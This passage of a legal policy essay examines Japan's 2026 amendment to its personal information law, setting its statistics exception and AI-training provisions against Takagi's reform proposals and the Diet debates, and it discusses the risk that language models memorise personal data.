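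This is plausible, but he found no document that shows why the wording changed. The essay also describes the framework of the 1997 recommendation as passing into EU law and then presents the 1995 directive as the next step, although the directive is two years older. The memorandum can show how European officials understood the rule, but the directive cannot have taken the rule from it. The plain wording of Recital 162 also counts against his reading, because a credit score does support a decision about a particular person. His better argument is that a literal reading would stop a hospital from comparing a patient's test result with a norm produced as a statistic.

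### Mori: what happens before aggregation

Ryoji Mori's objection concerns what happens before data is aggregated. A business may acquire data and then aggregate it, profile people and then aggregate the profiles, or pass data to another company that aggregates it. Mori considers it obvious that the acquisition, profiling or transfer needs separate assessment, and says the individual should be involved in all three cases.

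In his slides, Takagi answers that "it goes without saying" is not a reason. He sees no risk in aggregating profiles, because the danger lies in using a profile to decide something, not in generating it. He partly agrees about sharing, and says the law must bind the recipient to the statistical purpose and stop the data from passing from company to company. But he does not think this requires consent.

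I think Mori is right that there is a risk until the recipient has finished, because it still holds ordinary records that an employee could copy or a manager could use for something else. But I think consent is a poor remedy. In the official summary of opinions of April 2025, one contributor to the Commission's review pointed out that a duty on recipients does little if some never intended to obey it, and proposed outside certification. That would protect people better than asking each patient to judge a company he has never heard of.

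In a round-table published in May 2025, a lawyer named Kuroda gave the kind of reason Mori left out, which is that collecting data for statistics can itself change how people behave. Kuroda's example was a Danish database of circumcisions, where the counting might discourage a religious practice. Takagi replies that publishing contentious statistics is free expression, and that enough volunteers would produce much the same figures even if others refused. He adds that monitoring falls under the separate rule on proper acquisition. The point about volunteers is sound if the harm comes from the published figure. But a right to refuse would help a family that fears having its name in the database, even if refusing didn't change the figure.

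### When a model repeats what it read

The argument so far assumes that training produces an aggregate, but statistical methods don't always produce one. If the only person in a survey earns 4 million yen, the average is his income. Similarly, a regression line fitted to two borrowers with different incomes passes exactly through both points, so anyone who has the coefficients and knows one borrower's income can work out exactly what he repaid. Whether a result is an aggregate therefore depends on how much information the model can store relative to the amount of data, as well as on the method.

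Developers train a language model to predict the next word of its training text. The model cannot store all of a huge corpus, but it may memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them. If it is given the first half of the forum post about Sato's hospital stays and supplies the second half, its output is one man's medical history, not a pattern in a population.

Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara built their filter for sensitive information because of the risk that language models leak personal information, citing a 2022 study of that question by Huang, Shao and Chang. They did not measure how often a model repeats sensitive documents, but their paper shows that training data still contains plenty of sensitive information a model could memorise. The makers of two large public training sets, Common Corpus and Dolma, removed some personal information but did not report removing the more sensitive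 kinds. Those kinds were also removed from the later Dolma 3, but only from part of the data, such as PDFs.

The problem also came up in the Japanese review. According to the official summary, one contributor noted that it is hard to remove personal information from a model completely. This contributor concluded that the law should not be too strict, because if the slightest trace disqualified a model, developers would have to anonymise everything first and the model might learn less. Another wanted to allow training as long as the developer takes steps to keep personal information out of the output. A third broadly supported treating training as statistics, but warned that generative AI might reveal private facts and asked for careful discussion of whether the APPI should deal with that.

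Takagi's analogy is harder to defend under European law. Recital 162 describes a statistical result as aggregate data and not personal data, and the CNIL requires statistical results to be aggregated and anonymous. A model that will recite Sato's illness on request meets neither description, at least for that passage. This objection would hold even if Takagi were right about the rest of the recital.

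Neither the slides nor the February essay answers this question directly. The essay comes closest when it says that the memorandum was concerned with harmful decisions, and that "separate safeguards" govern data breaches and re-identification. The published prompts show that ChatGPT suggested this sentence and that Claude recommended it to keep opponents from switching to membership inference, which means working out whether somebody's data was in a training set. The sentence leaves the problem to another part of the law but doesn't specify what that part should require.

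According to a footnote, Kuroda asked whether a table is still statistical if one of its cells contains the number 1 and so describes a single person. Takagi replied that official statisticians have long dealt with this through disclosure control, which means checking and altering results so that they do not reveal individuals. He added that a 1 matters only when the column heading reveals something about the person. One could ask developers to do something similar, such as test a model for memorised passages and block them. But developers have no complete list of the passages a model might repeat, so they could not check them all in the way a statistician can check every cell containing a 1.

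Memorisation also weakens Takagi's reply to Sogabe. Takagi said that parameters never evaluate anyone by themselves, because somebody must supply data about the person. Suppose a landlord types only Sato's name and the name of his group into a chatbot and asks whether Sato would make a reliable tenant. If the model mentions the hospital visits from its training text, the damaging fact has come from the parameters and not from the landlord. Sato's data was used to create the model and is then used in a decision about him, which is the connection paragraph 13 forbids.

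Takagi could fairly answer that the landlord is making a decision, so the law should require him to use relevant and accurate data wherever he got it. That would help Sato against the landlord, but not if the person asking were a curious neighbour.

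## What would Takagi regulate instead, and how much of it did the 2026 amendment adopt?

Takagi wants lighter rules for organisations that only aggregate data and stricter rules for organisations that use data to make decisions about individuals. The July 2026 amendment moves substantially towards the lighter rules. It adds safeguards against misuse of the data, but does not require the data used for a decision to be relevant to that decision.

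### What Takagi asked for

In his January 2025 slides, Takagi describes Japan's general requirement of consent for sharing data as over-regulation. For data that an organisation only turns into statistics, he would also drop the duties that cover using data for new purposes, responding to individuals' requests and maintaining data quality. He would keep security duties, a legal ban on using the data to make decisions, and controls on passing it to others. Records would still count as personal data after the names were removed.

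For data that organisations use to evaluate people, he would add the following:

- a relevance requirement in the Act itself
- a right to make an organisation stop evaluating people with irrelevant data
- intervention by the Commission to enforce data quality where consent cannot protect people.

His example for the last item is schools. Suppose a city gives every pupil a tablet and keeps the logs. A parent can hardly refuse consent if the child needs the tablet for lessons. Takagi says the education ministry has overlooked whether anyone will use such data to evaluate pupils and, if so, how to make sure the decisions are sound. He wants the Commission to check both directly, mainly in public bodies. He would model this on the impact assessment Japan already has for files containing national identity numbers, adding checks on data quality and the use of data in decisions.

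### From proposal to Act

The Commission began its review in November 2023. According to its secretariat's timeline, it first made a proposal on consent on 5 February 2025, two weeks after Takagi presented his slides. The Commission proposed to waive consent for sharing personal data, and for acquiring sensitive information that was already public, if the data were used only to produce statistics. The waiver would include AI development that "can be classed as" producing statistics. The Commission's policy of 9 January 2026 kept this proposal and paired it with surcharges for misuse. The Cabinet approved the bill on 7 April, the Diet passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026.

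Takagi took part in the review, but the timing does not show that he influenced its outcome. Businesses wanted the same change, and most of those who had commented to the secretariat on generative AI already agreed about training. The official summary of opinions lists him among eight individual experts without attributing the opinions, and the January policy does not credit anyone with the idea.

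### What the exception permits

Watanabe, a lawyer who published a guide to the Act on the day it was promulgated, breaks the definition in Article 2(13) into five conditions. A business must start with a large amount of information. It must extract information about the elements and classify, compare or otherwise analyse it. The result must describe trends or characteristics of the whole, and must not be information about an individual. The Commission's rules must specify the activity as carrying little risk to people's rights and interests. Watanabe and colleagues noted in May that the bill did not regulate generative AI by name, but the government told the Diet that the definition can cover AI development.

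Two permissions depend on this definition.

Under Article 30-2(1), a business may acquire sensitive personal information without consent if the information is public at the time and the business acquires it only to produce statistics or to supply it to someone else for that purpose. The business must first publish its name and a description of the work, and keep that notice current for as long as it handles the information. It may use the information only as the notice describes.

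Under Article 30-2(5), a business may give personal data to another organisation without consent if the recipient needs it solely to produce statistics. The exception also covers data that has never been public, including sensitive data. Both sides must publish who they are and what the recipient will do, and record in writing that they are relying on the exception. The recipient must keep the data secure and may not share it again under the exception. Article 31-3 extends similar rules to information that relates to a person without identifying them, such as some browsing records.

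Misuse can lead to a surcharge, which is new to the APPI. A company that obtains records for statistics and then sells them unprocessed, or uses them for something else, must pay an amount equal to what it gained. The surcharge applies only if the case involves more than 1,000 people, the company failed to take due care, and the harm was not minor. Repeat offenders pay more, and companies that report themselves pay less. The deterrent looks weak for a first offence. If the Commission caught one offender in three, a surcharge equal to the gain would still let offenders profit on average, unless other penalties or lost business made up the difference.

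Developers cannot rely on any of these changes yet. Some provisions on penalties take effect on 17 January 2027. The statistics exception and the surcharges start on a date the Cabinet will set, no later than 16 July 2028. As of December 2026, a developer still needs consent under Article 20(2) to crawl sensitive information, unless one of the older exceptions applies. A hospital still generally needs consent under Article 27(1) to share its records with a company.

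### Training a language model on crawled text

The new permission would solve most of the crawler's problem with Article 20(2). Article 30-2(1) depends on whether the page is public, not on who wrote it, so a neighbour's blog post about a fraud conviction should qualify just as a newspaper's report would. The forum post about Sato's hospital stays should qualify too, if anyone can read it without logging in. The developer would no longer have to find Sato or work out whether he wrote the post.

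It would still have to publish its notice and keep it accurate as the training data and purposes change. A company that uses a single crawl both to train a model and to run a search engine may also need to separate the two operations, because producing statistics is not the "whole purpose" of the crawl. An open training corpus poses a similar problem, because its publisher cannot be sure that everyone who downloads it will only produce statistics.

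The finished model is also a problem, because Article 2(13) excludes results that are information about an individual, and a language model may repeat Sato's medical history. According to Watanabe, the government told the Diet that a developer who takes reasonable technical measures does not automatically break the rules if some link to individuals remains in the model. This standard is workable for developers, but it means a model could disclose Sato's illness even if its developer had complied with the exception.

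### Building a model from hospital records

Suppose ten hospitals give a company their patients' scans and diagnoses to build a model that detects pancreatic cancer. Once the exception takes effect, they could do so without asking the patients, as long as the hospitals and the company publish the arrangement and put it in writing. In the lower house, a member of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance asked whether the exception could cover unpublished medical histories with names and addresses attached. The government confirmed that it could, and that companies, public bodies and sole traders could all receive them.

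Opponents wanted hospitals to remove names before handing over data. According to Watanabe, the government replied that removing names is easy in a structured table but burdensome in free text, so it would not require removal in every case. It pointed instead to the condition that the recipient must need the data. A hospital that carelessly hands over names that are obviously unnecessary and easy to remove would break the law. The minister in charge, a former emergency doctor, gave follow-up scans for pancreatic cancer as an example where names are not needed.

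Doctors' duty of confidentiality is a separate obstacle. The health ministry said that using the exception does not automatically excuse a breach. Whether the disclosure is justified depends on the circumstances, and compliance with the exception counts in its favour. A hospital lawyer may therefore still hesitate after the Act takes effect. The hospital must also check the company's claims, because it could face a surcharge itself if it took the company's word and the company secretly built profiles of patients.

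Critics also objected that the general law would now be looser than an existing statute that lets only certified businesses handle medical data. The government answered that the exception serves a different purpose, and that requiring certification would create a barrier to entry and defeat the aim of encouraging data use. But without certification, patients must rely on penalties imposed after misuse.

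### Which AI development counts as statistics?

In *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察*, written before the bill existed, the legal scholar Fumio Shimpo (2025) supported the waiver in principle but found its boundary unclear. He asked whether the waiver would cover only data collected to build a model or also what a system learns in operation, and whether it would cover users' prompts and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data). He also pointed to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. A company could use it to assemble a customer list, which is plainly not statistics even though it involves AI.

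Watanabe answers some of this by asking whether the output "returns to" an individual. Learning general patterns of language from a huge corpus can qualify for the exception. Fine-tuning on particular people's preferences may not, and feeding people's personal data into a system to get answers about them may not either. In his guide, he puts AI that scores job applicants outside the exception in principle, and says AI that estimates a person's health risks needs careful examination.

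This test can mean two things. If it concerns only the people in the training data, it matches Takagi's distinction between creating a model and applying it. A bank could pool loan records to build a credit model, provided it did not use the pooled records to score the borrowers in them. If the test also concerns the people the model is later applied to, the credit model fails because its purpose is to score applicants. But the cancer model might then fail too, since it is useful only if a doctor can apply it to a patient.

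The definition fits the first meaning better, because a model's general parameters are not information about a future applicant. Watanabe's examples of hiring and health AI suggest the second. The government said that scoring individuals does not count as producing statistics, but that leaves open whether building a scoring tool does. When asked how the law would control the use of AI results in hiring, lending and insurance, the government pointed to the APPI's ban on improper use and to laws on discrimination in particular fields. That answer makes most sense if at least some models built under the exception may later be used to evaluate people. The Commission will have to settle the question in its rules under Article 2(13).

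The Act partly resolves Shimpo's other doubts. He thought it practically impossible to prove that a large data set contains no sensitive information, and wanted a system designed on the assumption that it does. Article 30-2 adopts that assumption. He also asked how the waiver would fit the rules on sending data abroad. A foreign recipient must have a system that meets Japanese standards, and the government said the exception does not relax the existing transfer rules. Shimpo also warned that training on sensitive data might produce discriminatory AI, which the exception does not specifically address.

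### Other objections in the Diet

An expert witness told the Diet that training a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, is not anonymisation. Someone might reconstruct training data from the model or infer whose data was in it. The government replied that the exception requires developers to process data until it is no longer information about individuals, and that this makes the risk extremely low. This reply assumes that the processing achieves that result, which the witness had questioned. The government also accepted that no general technique can prove that someone's information has been completely removed from a model, but it declined to require advance review or outside audits.

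Supporters and critics described the exception differently. Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, presents it as a limited opening within a stricter law. The office of the opposition politician Ryo Koriyama (2026) warned in slides of 13 June that the bill could shift the Act towards data flows without the person's involvement. Both are partly right, because the exception tightly limits what recipients may do but lets them receive a broad range of data.

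On 8 July an upper house committee rejected an amendment from three parliamentary groups, including the Constitutional Democrats, that would have kept sensitive information out of the exception. Committees in each house also attached a 14-point supplementary resolution, which guides the government but does not change the Act. The lower house committee asked for measures against re-identification, but asked the government not to interpret "statistics" so narrowly that the exception shrank. The upper house committee asked only that the government interpret the term "properly". It added that developers' safeguards should account for the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. It also wanted the Commission to prioritise sensitive data in its supervision, and to revise the medical guidelines to explain how the exception fits with confidentiality and research ethics.

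### How the Act compares with Takagi's list

The comparison below relies on Watanabe's account of the Act.

| Takagi's proposal | The 2026 Act |
|---|---|
| No consent to share data for statistics | Adopted, with duties to publish and agree in writing |
| No consent to crawl text that mentions people | Largely adopted for public pages, but sensitive information remains a special category |
| Aggregation is not a new purpose | No general rule among the listed changes, though the Commission's earlier guidance partly covers it |
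| No duties to disclose, correct or stop use, and no data quality duties | No such exemption among the listed changes |
| Security duties | Kept, and applied to recipients |
| No decisions about individuals from data held for statistics | Adopted in substance through limits on use |
| Control over onward transfer | Adopted |
| A relevance requirement | Not adopted |
| A right to stop decisions based on irrelevant data | Not adopted, though some people gain other rights to stop use |
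| Commission intervention on data quality | Wider powers to issue orders, but no new data quality standard |

The Act comes closest to Takagi's proposals on data sharing. It replaces the consent requirement with a binding purpose and restrictions on passing the data on, much as Takagi recommended in his reply to Mori. It also addresses his complaint that Japan's rules on sharing data for its original purpose are stricter than the GDPR's. A separate new exception removes the consent requirement where sharing clearly matches what the person expects, as when a booking site passes a guest's details to a hotel.

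South Korea went further in relieving organisations of requests from individuals. Its 2020 reform, which Takagi cites, lets them process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving, and exempts them from requests to access, correct or delete it. The reform survived a constitutional challenge in 2023. Korean organisations must pseudonymise the data first, a condition Japan's government refused to impose.

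The amendment lets people demand that a business stop using their facial recognition data, and gives children under 16 a similar right, in both cases even if the business has done nothing wrong. These rights depend on the type of data or the person's age, whereas Takagi's would depend on whether the data is relevant to the decision. For example, the amendment gives no new right to an adult whose lender judges him by his taste in music.

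The Act also treats children differently from how Takagi would. When a child is under 16, it generally requires businesses to deal with a parent or other legal representative, including to obtain consent. This does little to help parents who cannot realistically refuse a school's request. A new duty to give priority to the child's best interests is closer to what Takagi wants, but it does not require a school to show that each item it uses to assess a pupil is relevant.

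The amendment's largest omission is a relevance requirement, because Takagi's case for freeing the creation stage depends on control at the application stage. Under the Act, a lender still has no express duty to show a rational link between musical taste and creditworthiness. Article 19 bans uses that may encourage or induce unlawful or unjust acts. That could apply to a company that helps a landlord discriminate illegally, but it is less clear that it applies to a lender whose formula accurately predicts credit risk from seemingly irrelevant data.

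Under the Commission's policy, the surcharge rules apply to a business that supplies personal information to someone it can expect to engage in "unjust discriminatory treatment". Takagi defines any decision based on irrelevant data as discrimination, so a court or the Commission could in theory read the phrase his way. Nothing in the policy indicates that the Commission intends this.

The Act provides for a review every three years, and both supplementary resolutions call for the government to keep studying rules on profiling. But they describe the problem as companies inferring people's beliefs and other sensitive facts from the adverts they view and the things they buy. Takagi thinks such inferences are harmless until somebody bases a decision on them, so the government could restrict inference without adopting the rule he wants.
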